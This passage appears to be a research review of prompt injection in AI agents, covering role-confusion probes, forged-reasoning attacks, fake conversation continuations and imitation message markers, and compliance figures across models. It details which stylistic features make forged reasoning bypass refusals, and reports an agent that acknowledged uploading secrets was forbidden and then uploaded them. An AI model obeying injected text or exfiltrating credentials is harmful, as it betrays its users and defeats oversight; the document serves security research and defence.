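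G. and Lindsey found both mechanisms in short conversations, and they acknowledge that neither has been tested where an agent's own text alternates with tool results. Li and colleagues also name agents as the next case to study. The results may not carry over to agents, because an agent often writes only a line or two between long documents, which leaves little text for surprise to accumulate over. An agent's plans also change with what it reads. If a user asks about a museum's opening hours and a web page shows that the museum is closed for repairs, the agent's answer will differ from whatever it planned when the user asked. Comparing that answer with the old plan could make the agent's own words look like someone else's.

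## Why does outside text pass for the user's or the model's own?

Li and colleagues changed a passage's tag and kept its words. An attacker can change only the words of a web page, because the harness assigns its tag. Ye and colleagues studied that situation and concluded that models judge a passage's role mainly by how it sounds. In what they call role confusion, text that imitates the user or the model's reasoning gains the authority of that role, whatever its tag.

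### Reading the role a model assigns

Ye and colleagues measured role confusion with role probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal states to identify which role it assigns to each token. Ordinary conversations are poor training data for these probes because a text's style nearly always matches its role tag, so a probe might learn to recognise questions instead of tags.

Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and made five copies of each passage, one under every role tag. The copies have the same words, so a probe can tell them apart only by how the tag affects the internal states of the words after it. In some models the answer always follows a block of reasoning, so they added random filler elsewhere to keep position from revealing the role.

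For an internal state h, the probe computes a score s_r = w_r · h + b_r for each role r, where training sets the weights w_r and b_r. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(r | h) = exp(s_r) / Σ exp(s_k)

The probe has learned to detect only the effect of tags, so a high reading on text with no tag or the wrong tag means that something else in the text has a similar effect.

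The first test used a short conversation in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes, then where and when to plant them in Austin, Texas. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning tokens an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's tokens and 5% for the answer tokens. When Ye and colleagues removed all the tags, the average for the reasoning tokens was 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside a user message, it was 85%, and the probe gave the same tokens only a 2% probability of being user text.

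They repeated the test on four models with 200 real conversations, this time placing everything under the tool tag, as if it had come from a web page. These are the average readings for text that users had written:

| Model | "User" under the user tag | "User" under the tool tag | "Tool" under the tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
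| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tested model wrote the assistant's answers in these conversations, and their "assistant" reading stayed at 85% to 98% under the tool tag. An agent that reopens its own notes with a file tool may therefore represent them as assistant text. But Ye and colleagues did not compare these answers with another model's, so the result could be due to a general assistant style rather than to who wrote them.

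They conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the network's internal states. Their measurements support a weaker claim. Suppose a probe chooses between two roles, and each tag moves the score 2 points towards its own role. On neutral text, the probe gives the correct role a probability of 88%. If a reasoning style moves the score 5 points towards reasoning, text in that style under the user's tag scores 5 − 2 = 3. The probe then gives reasoning a probability of 95%, even though the tag has had its full effect. The network could also represent the tag in directions that this probe doesn't read. That would fit Li and colleagues' finding that the tag alone can change which messages a model claims as its own, since their messages had identical words and style could not outweigh the tag.

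### Forged reasoning

If a model treats reasoning-style text as its own reasoning, it should also act on the text's conclusions. Ye and colleagues tested this with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety benchmark. For each request, a second model wrote a short passage that imitated the tested model's reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. The researchers put the request and the passage in a single user message and sent it once. The second model then judged whether the reply gave the harmful information.

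The six targets were OpenAI models from 2025. They complied with 0% to 4% of the requests when these were sent alone or with standard attacks. With the forged reasoning, average compliance rose to about 60%. Compliance was above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% for three versions of GPT-5. Models from three Chinese companies complied 74% to 92% of the time.

Forged reasoning also worked when it reached the agent through a tool. An agent had to summarise 100 Wikipedia pages, each with a hidden instruction to send a file of credentials to an outside server. The instruction alone succeeded at most 2% of the time, except with gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised success to between 56% and 70%. In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands. The agent noted that uploading secrets was forbidden, then uploaded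 them anyway.

Two variations help explain why the forgery works. In one, the researchers replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the user owning a lucky coin. Success hardly changed (60% compared with 63%), so the models were not weighing the quality of the argument. In the other, the researchers kept the argument but had a model reword it in ordinary prose, and success fell from 61% to 10%.

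They also removed features of the style separately, which they report for gpt-oss-20b:

| What the rewording changed | "Reasoning" reading | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| The phrase "The user" | 65% | 42% |
| The five most typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped, fragmentary sentences | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style | 20% | 10% |

Sentence structure mattered most, but one two-word phrase accounted for 19 percentage points. The probe also reacted to a missing space. In this model's format, reasoning begins directly after a marker, with no space, so an opening "The" is a different token from a "The" in mid-sentence. Only the opening token pushed the probe's reading strongly towards reasoning.

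Ye and colleagues infer that the models mistook the forgery for conclusions they had already reached, but a learned habit could produce the same results. OpenAI trained o4-mini and the gpt-oss models to reason about safety policies before they answer. In that training, a passage that checks a policy and ends in "allowed" would usually come before a helpful reply. A model might continue this pattern without representing the passage as its own. The results with absurd justifications fit both explanations, because neither requires the model to examine the argument.

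### Readings that predict success

The probe's reading is taken before the model writes anything, so Ye and colleagues could check whether it predicts what happens next. On gpt-oss-20b, the average "reasoning" reading was 79% for forged reasoning and 68% for the model's real reasoning. In a later write-up, they suggest that the forgeries exaggerate the typical features of the reasoning style. The reading starts low and climbs during a forged passage, so they speculate that very long attacks work by letting the confusion build up.

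They sorted 626 attempts by this reading, half with the original forgeries and half with the reworded ones. Attacks in the group with the lowest readings succeeded 9% of the time, and those in the highest group 90%. Much of this difference may reflect the rewording, since the original forgeries have high readings and the reworded ones have low readings. It is hard to tell how much the reading predicts beyond that, because the paper gives the success rate of the original forgeries on gpt-oss-20b as above 80% in one place and as 61% in another. If the first figure applies here, 90% is only a little higher than the average for the original forgeries.

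The second prediction test is cleaner because Ye and colleagues kept the command to send the file identical and varied only the text around it, using 212 frames. Some frames stated in plain words that the user, the assistant or a tool had written the command. Others borrowed or altered the message markers of other models, which gpt-oss-20b reads as ordinary text, and 30 made no claim about the source. The researchers then measured the "user" reading on the words of the command alone.

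Merely claiming to be the user raised the "user" reading. Frames that made this claim were 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by that reading. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose almost steadily with the reading, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

To separate the reading from the claim, they fitted a logistic regression, which models the log of the odds of success:

ln(odds) = −2.16 + 6.01 · U + 0.84 (if the frame names the user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool)

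U is the "user" reading, from 0 to 1. Among frames with the same stated role, raising U by 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8. The reading therefore helps predict success beyond what the stated role predicts.

### Why later text looks less like a system message

System messages are supposed to outrank everything else, but earlier studies found that they lose influence as they get longer. To test whether position could explain this, Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens from the start.

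The "system" reading was close to 100% for the untagged text at the beginning and fell almost steadily from there, and the real system message got only about 5%. If gpt-oss-20b relied on the tag, the reading should have jumped at the tag. Even when the system message came first, its reading dropped quickly from one token to the next. The probe could not have learned this pattern from its training data, where every role appeared at the same positions. The model had probably learned it, because system messages nearly always come first.

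The reading also helped to predict which instruction the model would follow in 160 prompts where the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions. A regression on the ratio of the "system" reading to the "user" reading scored 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. The score is the chance of ranking a random case in which the model followed the user's instruction above a random case in which it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

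This matters for agents because harnesses may add rules or reminders late in a long context. If the pattern holds there, the model may give such a reminder little of the authority its tag is meant to confer, and may treat the last paragraphs of a long system message the same way. But Ye and colleagues tested only one model, and they trained its probe on passages of at most 1,024 tokens. An agent's context can be a hundred times as long, and the probe's readings may not mean the same thing at that length.

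### Does the misreading cause the failure?

Rewording a forgery changes more than its apparent role. Ye and colleagues told the rewriting model to avoid unusual syntax, repetition and terminology. A forgery that states several times that a request is allowed may therefore lose some of those repetitions, along with the policy vocabulary that OpenAI's models learned to act on. The fall from 61% to 10% shows that wording matters a great deal, but not that it works by changing the role the model assigns.

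The direct test is to change the model's internal state without changing the text. Mogford, who tests AI systems professionally by attacking them, tried this on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests. After finding effects in the same direction as the main results, Mogford steered the model's internal states along the probe's "reasoning" direction. Attack success barely changed. When steering brought the original and reworded forgeries to the same probe reading of about 0.93, the originals still succeeded 75% of the time and the reworded ones 25%.

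That seemed to show that the probe detects a signal that accompanies the behaviour but doesn't cause it. But Mogford then steered along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should have changed behaviour if any steering could. This also had almost no effect, so steering was too weak a method to support any conclusion. A stronger method, replacing the internal states of a forgery with those of its reworded version, cut the attack success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size lowered it by as much.

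Mogford gives two other reasons to suspect that the role reading accompanies a forgery's success without causing it. About 95% of the difference between the internal states of original and reworded forgeries lies outside the directions that the probe reads, and the reading stopped predicting success once the style was held constant. Neither is decisive. Most of that difference could be variation in wording that doesn't affect success, while the small remainder does. The second result comes from 16 requests in a single style, which leave little variation for a probe to predict from.

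In reply to Mogford, Ye agreed that the probe's directions measure an internal role feature and are not the feature itself, and conceded that rewording changes many things at once. But Ye based the causal claim on the experiment with the fixed command. In that experiment, whatever links the "user" reading to success must vary with real role tags, respond to a false claim about the source, and influence compliance. Ye argued that anything meeting all three conditions is either the perceived role or part of it.

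The argument, which Ye compares to instrumental variables in economics, also depends on the assumption that a frame affects compliance only through the perceived role. But a frame that imitates message markers also separates the command from the surrounding article, which could increase compliance by making the command stand out. Controlling for the stated role doesn't remove this effect, because frames with the same stated role still differ in how sharply they separate the command.

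Better interventions have since supported Ye's side. In one experiment, researchers gave gpt-oss-20b the same command after a claim that the user had written it and after a claim that a tool had, then measured the difference in the model's internal states. Shifting the command's internal states towards "user" raised the attack success rate from almost zero to nearly 80%, and shifting them towards "tool" cut the success rate of an otherwise effective attack to almost zero. The measured difference may also reflect other ways the two claims differed, and the experiment didn't cover forged reasoning.

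*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect outside prompt injection. Its prompts included a claim endorsing an answer to a question, and attributed the same claim either to a verified expert or to the user. Models deferred more to the expert. Replacing the internal signal for "expert" with the one for "user", without changing the text, removed 55% to 61% of that gap in three models. These prompts named the speaker, so the models did not have to infer a role from style, but the result makes it more plausible that an internal representation of who is speaking affects what a model does.

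The layer at which researchers intervene also matters. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a probe could detect from the early layers of Qwen3-4B whether a prompt contained an attack, but changing the internal states before layer 19 had a negligible effect on compliance. So a probe that predicts whether an attack will succeed may be reading the cause, an early contributor to it, or something merely correlated with it.

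### The October 2026 re-test

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared a role probe with four other internal signals on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model read 2,000 texts with injected instructions and 1,000 harmless texts in the same format. The score is again a probability, here that a signal ranks a random attack above a random harmless text. Over all attacks, the role probe scored 0.707 on Qwen and 0.770 on Gemma, well above chance. The best signal for each model scored higher, at 0.836 on Qwen and 0.935 on Gemma.

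Gupta and Tembey then separated the attacks that the model followed from those it didn't:

| Signal | Qwen, followed | Qwen, not followed | Gemma, followed | Gemma, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moving from the task to the outside text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Probe for recent exposure to an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
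| Attack-related concepts in the internal states | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Probe for the presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The last two signals were stronger for attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily represent a blatant injection as suspicious and so reject it. The role probe's signal was stronger for attacks that succeeded, as role confusion predicts. But attention distinguished successful attacks from failed ones even better on both models, so an apparent change of role is not the best available sign that an injection is working.

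The re-test used a different measure from Ye and colleagues. Gupta and Tembey measured how much the injected text looked like a system message, not how much it looked like the user's text or the model's reasoning, and they placed it in a user message under the heading "External content" rather than in a tool result. They also strengthened some attacks by adding a sentence that presented the injected instruction as authoritative, and kept only the strengthened versions that succeeded. These make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, and the added sentence could itself make the text look more like a system message. This is unlikely to explain the result for Qwen, where only 53 of 800 successful attacks included the added sentence and the gap between successful and failed attacks was much larger.

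### Larger and newer models

Ye and colleagues applied their probes to four open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and took the readings that predict attack success from the smallest, gpt-oss-20b. They report that user and assistant text were easy to separate in every model they tested, but that few models represented reasoning as distinctly as gpt-oss-20b. The 85% for reasoning under the user's tag may therefore be much less typical of other models than the results for user text under the tool tag.

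The forged-reasoning attack worked on larger closed models, but outsiders can't read their internal states, so its success is only indirect evidence of role confusion. By June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that leading closed models mostly resisted the attack, apparently because they had learned to distrust reasoning that didn't sound like theirs. Such a model would still be judging by style, and an attacker who imitated that style more closely might succeed. Ye and colleagues also warn that a model that doubts its own reasoning may stop acting on it, which would make its written reasoning a poorer guide to what it will do. Misleading content can still fool newer open models about who sent a message, as Edelman and colleagues found with Qwen3.5-27B.

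## How much of prompt injection comes from a mistaken source?

Clearer marking of sources would help an agent that mistakes a web page's instruction for its user's, but it would do little for an agent that identifies the source correctly and ignores which roles take priority.

Researchers can separate the two failures in several ways. They can record what the model does and, in the same run, ask it who sent the instruction or read its internal states with a role probe. They can keep the instruction fixed and vary only the cues to its source. They can also compare how often the model follows the same instruction when it is injected and when it comes from a real user.

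A simple calculation shows what the last comparison measures. Let c be the rate at which a model carries out a request that it takes to be the user's, and o the rate at which it carries out a request that it knows came from a tool. Let q be the share of injections that it mistakes for the user's words. Injections then succeed at the rate

q · c + (1 − q) · o

If the model never knowingly obeys a tool, o is zero, and q equals the injection success rate divided by c. Suppose that injections succeed 20% of the time. If the model grants 80% of the same requests when they come from a real user, it mistook the source in a quarter of the cases. If it grants only 20% of them to the user, it mistook the source every time, and the other injections failed only because it refuses those requests from anyone. If o is above zero, the ratio overstates q.

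### Compliance with a real user as the baseline

Edelman and colleagues made this comparison in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing prompt injection. For each of six models, they drew more than a hundred random pairs of "workspace" tasks, one for the user and one for the attacker. In the control, the model finished the user's task, and the user then asked for the attacker's task. In the injection runs, the user asked only for the first task, and a tool result contained a fake continuation of the conversation in which the user asked for the second.

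| Model | Followed when the user asked | Followed when injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 5 was just as reluctant to follow its real user as it was to follow injected text. Its 29.7% therefore gives no sign that it could tell the two apart, though the figure alone suggests a fairly resistant model. The excess over 100% is within the margin of error.

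These results assume an attacker who can put any characters except special tokens into a tool result. AgentDojo normally converts tool results to YAML, which escapes (rewrites) some characters so that they can't pass for formatting. With YAML, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 86.6%, but the attack on Opus 5 failed. When Edelman and colleagues switched to JSON and escaped quotation marks and line breaks, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. So Opus 5's resistance seems to have depended on how the harness formatted tool results.

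In a second test, the attacker's requests were no more suspicious than the user's. Edelman and colleagues used 24 tasks written by Claude Opus 5, involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. Any of them could serve as the user's task or the attacker's. The injections succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and more than 98% of the time against Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 72.5% of them, although it had shown almost no resistance in AgentDojo.

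A high ratio could also come from a model that knowingly obeys tools as readily as users, but evidence from two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, counts against this. When a user quoted part of a message and asked who had sent it, both models misattributed part of the tool result in all 1,000 injected conversations and in none of the 1,000 clean ones. They made this mistake only with injections they also acted on.

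However, an injection can easily change these answers. When the researchers added a sentence to the injections telling the model how to answer questions about sources, Gemma correctly named the tool as the source every time and Qwen did so in 75% of conversations, yet the injections still worked. A correct answer about the source is therefore weak evidence that the model acted on a correct judgment.

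### Misleading content against fake structure

Ye and colleagues argued that models judge a passage's role mainly by its style. Edelman and colleagues compared the effect of style with that of the other cue an attacker can imitate, the markers around a message. In their "Who Said What" test, they gave the model a conversation, picked a few words that occurred only once in it, and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. They then compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No".

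One version merged several consecutive messages from a real conversation into a single message and asked about a passage in the middle that had originally come from another role, so only the content was misleading. The other version filled every message with random web text, so that neither subject nor style gave away the sender, and surrounded the passage with imitation markers. The results for fake structure are closer to a worst case because they come from the most effective of several imitations tried on each model.

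The models relied on content and structure to different degrees. Fake structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did, while GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to content. The results also changed with the wording of the question, so they give only a rough profile of each model. Still, they help to explain why attacks that combine both cues work on so many models.

To see how training produces such habits, Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations. Users and tools drew their words from different distributions, and so did the replies to each, so the network could predict a reply well only by working out who had spoken last. Training had three stages:

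- In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no markers at all, and the rest had markers made of ordinary tokens.
- In instruction tuning, special tokens separated the messages, as in a real chat format.
- In adversarial training, half of the conversations included messages in another role's vocabulary, followed by replies that suited the true role.

After instruction tuning, imitation markers had little effect, but the network misidentified the source of a tool message written in the user's vocabulary. After adversarial training, the network resisted misleading vocabulary but became vulnerable to imitation markers, and an attack that used both remained nearly as effective as before. The network had learned to identify the source from the latest role word at the start of an apparent message, whether or not the marker before it was real.

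A version that Edelman and colleagues constructed by hand shows why adversarial training leaves this gap. In simplified form, the network scores each position j in the text and reads the role from the position with the highest score:

score(j) = κ · j + β · (role_j + real_j + η · fake_j)

The first term favours recent text. The terms in brackets indicate whether the token is a role word, whether a real start marker comes just before it, and whether an imitation does. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much an imitation counts. At η = 0 the network always finds the true role, and at η = 1 it uses the attacker's. But in a conversation without imitations, fake_j is zero everywhere, so η does not affect the output. The last two stages of training contained no imitations, so they provided no training signal to lower η. The construction illustrates how the failure can arise but does not prove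 that training finds this exact solution.

Qwen3.5-27B behaved much like the miniature. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist fake structure, then tested both on kinds of injection left out of training. The table gives the share of correct answers about who sent a message.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake structure |
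|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy handled new examples of the trick it had trained on, but almost none of that skill carried over to the other trick. Training on both might teach a model to handle both. Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may learn to resist these attacks, but they doubt that adding one special case after another will teach a model to rely on the special tokens.

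Edelman and colleagues therefore built a detector that uses the harness's record of which passages came from a tool. A role probe then only has to show where the model treats such a passage as something else. They trained the probe on whole conversations filled with random tokens, so that it could learn nothing from style, whereas Ye and colleagues had trained theirs on single passages. The detector flags a tool result if any one token in it scores too high, which stops an attacker from hiding an injection in harmless text.

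On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the detector caught more than 99% of the injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, with no false alarms on about 2,000 clean examples. It did better than probes trained directly on injections and also caught the injections that coached the model on how to answer. By design, though, it can catch only attacks in which the model mistakes the source.

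### Conflicts in which the source is plain

Studies of conflicting instructions come closer to testing obedience alone, because they don't disguise the source of any instruction. Early results were poor. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that models did not reliably prioritize system messages over user messages, even in simple formatting conflicts. In *IHEval* (2025), strict wording swayed models regardless of which instruction had higher priority.

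*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. Given only one instruction from a pair, each model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system message gave one instruction and the user gave the other, the models followed the system message between 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 96% of the time.

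The effect of the system role was measured as how often a model followed an instruction in the system message over one in the user's message, minus how often it followed the same instruction when both were in the user's message and it came first. The difference was +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B and −0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that could not tell the two arrangements apart would score about zero. Llama can apparently tell them apart, but it gives an instruction less weight in the system message, when it should give it more.

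Another explanation is possible, because putting the two instructions in separate messages changes more than their roles. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the text of conflicting instructions fixed and varied where and how they appeared, in 1,080 scenarios with 14 open models. When the two instructions shared a message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first. When they were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. Llama's negative score could therefore come partly from a preference for the latest message, regardless of who wrote it.

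The system role gave surprisingly little protection in these scenarios. When an operator's policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, the models followed the policy in 6% to 17% of cases for Qwen 3, 12% to 42% for Qwen 3.5, and 63% and 76% for the two gpt-oss models. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed the policy less often in the system message than as labelled text at the start of a user message. The cause may be the policy's position relative to the tool definitions, which the chat formats also put in the system or developer message.

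Models followed tool results fairly often, given that tools are at the bottom of the ranking. When the user and a tool gave conflicting instructions, gpt-oss-20b sided with the user in 77% of the replies that followed one of them, and Qwen3-14B with its reasoning off did so in 53%. The tool's instruction was not disguised as coming from another source, so the models seem to have obeyed it knowing where it came from. However, the tool was reading a configuration file, which an agent may have good reason to follow. A role probe might also still have found confusion, because a short command sounds like a user.

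Another of their experiments comes closer to testing obedience alone. Each instruction had a priority number, and a rule in the prompt gave precedence to the lower number, so the model didn't need to identify who was speaking. Qwen3.5-122B followed the rule in 76% of its decided replies with reasoning off and 95% with it on. Models can therefore fail to apply a ranking even when it is written in the prompt, although reasoning first removes much of the error.

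Replies seldom show which failure has occurred. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of replies that settled a conflict between two instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. Internal states show more, but not necessarily about the source. Balp-Straffon and colleagues applied a probe to Llama-3.1-8B just before the answer, and it predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% balanced accuracy. A classifier given only the type and style of the instructions reached 80%.

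Edelman and colleagues cite this as evidence that models encode beliefs about where instructions come from. It doesn't establish that, because the probe predicts which instruction the model will follow, and a model could choose based on position or wording. Steering along a related direction raised genuine compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts. This shows that steering can change which instruction the model follows, but not whether the model already represented who gave each one.

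### Why published injection rates differ

Companies mostly report how often injections succeed, without dividing by the rate for a real user. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, gives results for a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions. It also gives results for an adaptive attacker, a program that Gray Swan trained against earlier Claude models on the same 40 coding scenarios it then used for the test. Both models in this table reasoned before acting:

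| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, one attempt | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Fixed attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Adaptive attacks, share of attempts | 2.68% | 9.26% |
| Adaptive attacks, scenarios with a success in 200 attempts | 27 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The same with Anthropic's injection probes on | 11 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 is the safer model against the fixed attacks but the weaker one against the adaptive attacker. Gray Swan chose the fixed attacks because they worked on many models. A developer can train against attacks of a known kind, but an adaptive attacker looks for whatever still works.

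A fixed set of attacks also becomes outdated. When Opus 5 was released, its attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The 4.8% in the later system card comes from a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The Decoder also reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, though the same model treated Edelman and colleagues' forged requests like requests from its user.

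The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt against Opus 5 had an independent 2.68% chance of success, 200 attempts would give the adaptive attacker a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in a given scenario. It should therefore have succeeded in practically all 40 scenarios, but it succeeded in 27. The successes must therefore cluster, with some scenarios very easy to break and others very hard, which an average over attempts doesn't show.

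Attack success rates vary just as much with the kind of software the agent is using. VentureBeat reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200 attempts.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar split in OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, with low failure rates when the attack comes directly through chat and higher ones when it arrives through tools and outside content. The best comparison with Google's models is again Gray Swan's fixed set, on which Gemini 3.7 Flash had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most other companies' models were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's models ran with its standard blocking classifiers, and Anthropic does not know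 what safeguards the others had.

None of these numbers is the rate in deployment. Real attackers usually don't know the exact task and harness, and repeated attempts risk detection, so the adaptive test may overstate the danger. But an attacker can send one email to thousands of inboxes and needs only a few agents to obey it. The rate users experience also depends on how much hostile text their agents read and what the harness filters out or blocks.

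Low rates are also weak evidence about source attribution, because a model may refuse to cause the irreversible harm in Gray Swan's scenarios, such as leaking private data or destroying files, no matter who seems to be asking. But they do weaken one explanation of the ratios near 100%, that the model knowingly obeys tools as readily as users. Such a model would probably follow far more of these ordinary injections.

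### Injections that need no mistaken source

Some attacks would succeed even against a model that attributed every word to its correct source. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and an attacker has changed the account number on it. The agent follows only the user's instructions and correctly treats the invoice as outside information, but it believes the account number and sends the money to the attacker.

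False claims can be very persuasive to models when presented as authoritative. Laddha and colleagues cite an experiment from *Authority Bias in Language Models* in which a note from a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer to a trivia question. In seven of eight models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of answers that had been correct. The models overestimated the note's reliability, which they could do without mistaking it for the user's words or their own reasoning.

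Persuasion can also work without the agent mistaking where the text came from. An email correctly identified as a stranger's can still convince an agent that a colleague urgently needs a file. The security vendor Penligent reports that OpenAI's guidance of March 2026 describes the most effective real attacks as increasingly similar to social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. Some of these stories include a false identity. If a stranger claims in an email to be a colleague, the agent can believe the lie about who sent it and still know that the text came from a tool.

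The boundary is hardest to draw when users delegate their authority. Someone who tells an agent to "do what the email from the landlord asks" has turned part of a tool result into instructions, and the agent then has to decide which of the email's requests the user meant to include. A role probe would correctly classify both the email and the altered invoice as text from a tool, so it doesn't help in either case.

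## Do a model's own errors lead it into more errors?

An agent's own mistakes stay in its context alongside text from other sources, and the model rereads them before each later step. It may reuse a wrong value from an earlier step. Seeing its mistakes may also make it more likely to make new ones, an effect that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

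Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and has a constant 1% chance of an error at each. It makes one error on average. Now suppose that the first error raises the rate to 5% for the rest of the run. On average, the agent takes (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/0.01 ≈ 63.4 steps at the lower rate and the other 36.6 at the higher one, so the expected number of errors is

0.01 × 63.4 + 0.05 × 36.6 ≈ 2.5

The chance of a perfect run is 37% in both cases, because self-conditioning raises the error rate only after the first error. Runs with at least one error average 3.9 errors with self-conditioning and 1.6 without it. A benchmark that counts only perfect runs would therefore not detect self-conditioning.

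### A running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to be so simple that a model could fail only by making mistakes in carrying it out. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter English words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total.

The experiment used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family almost always got the first turn right. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

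That could happen with a constant error rate, so Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy. A turn counts as correct if the model made the right change to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Turn accuracy fell as the conversation went on, which a constant error rate can't explain. The cause could be the growing length of the context or the errors in it.

To separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of length, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which they attributed to length. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of errors.

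Larger models handled long histories better. Three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen3) were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy also dropped as the share of errors rose, and their size did not prevent this. Comparing the size of the drops is slightly biased against large models, because a model that starts near 100% has more accuracy to lose.

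Reasoning made the biggest difference. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text in the most likely way. Their software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, so the wrong totals were unlikely to influence it. Prompting ordinary models to work step by step did not stop earlier errors from leading to more errors.

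Telling models to check the previous total before continuing helped Gemma models in the early turns, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns worked better, and the model stayed accurate for more turns when it saw less of its history. This works because the task requires only the latest total, whereas an agent's work usually depends on more of its history.

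Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in published records of failed agent runs, counting those in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures resembled self-conditioning on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shop, and 48% on simulated household tasks. These figures are only suggestive, because an agent that doesn't know how to do something will also fail at it repeatedly.

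### A count that never slips until something disturbs it

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored the parts of a similar task separately. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, received 400 records one at a time. For each, it had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. The model's replies stayed in its history.

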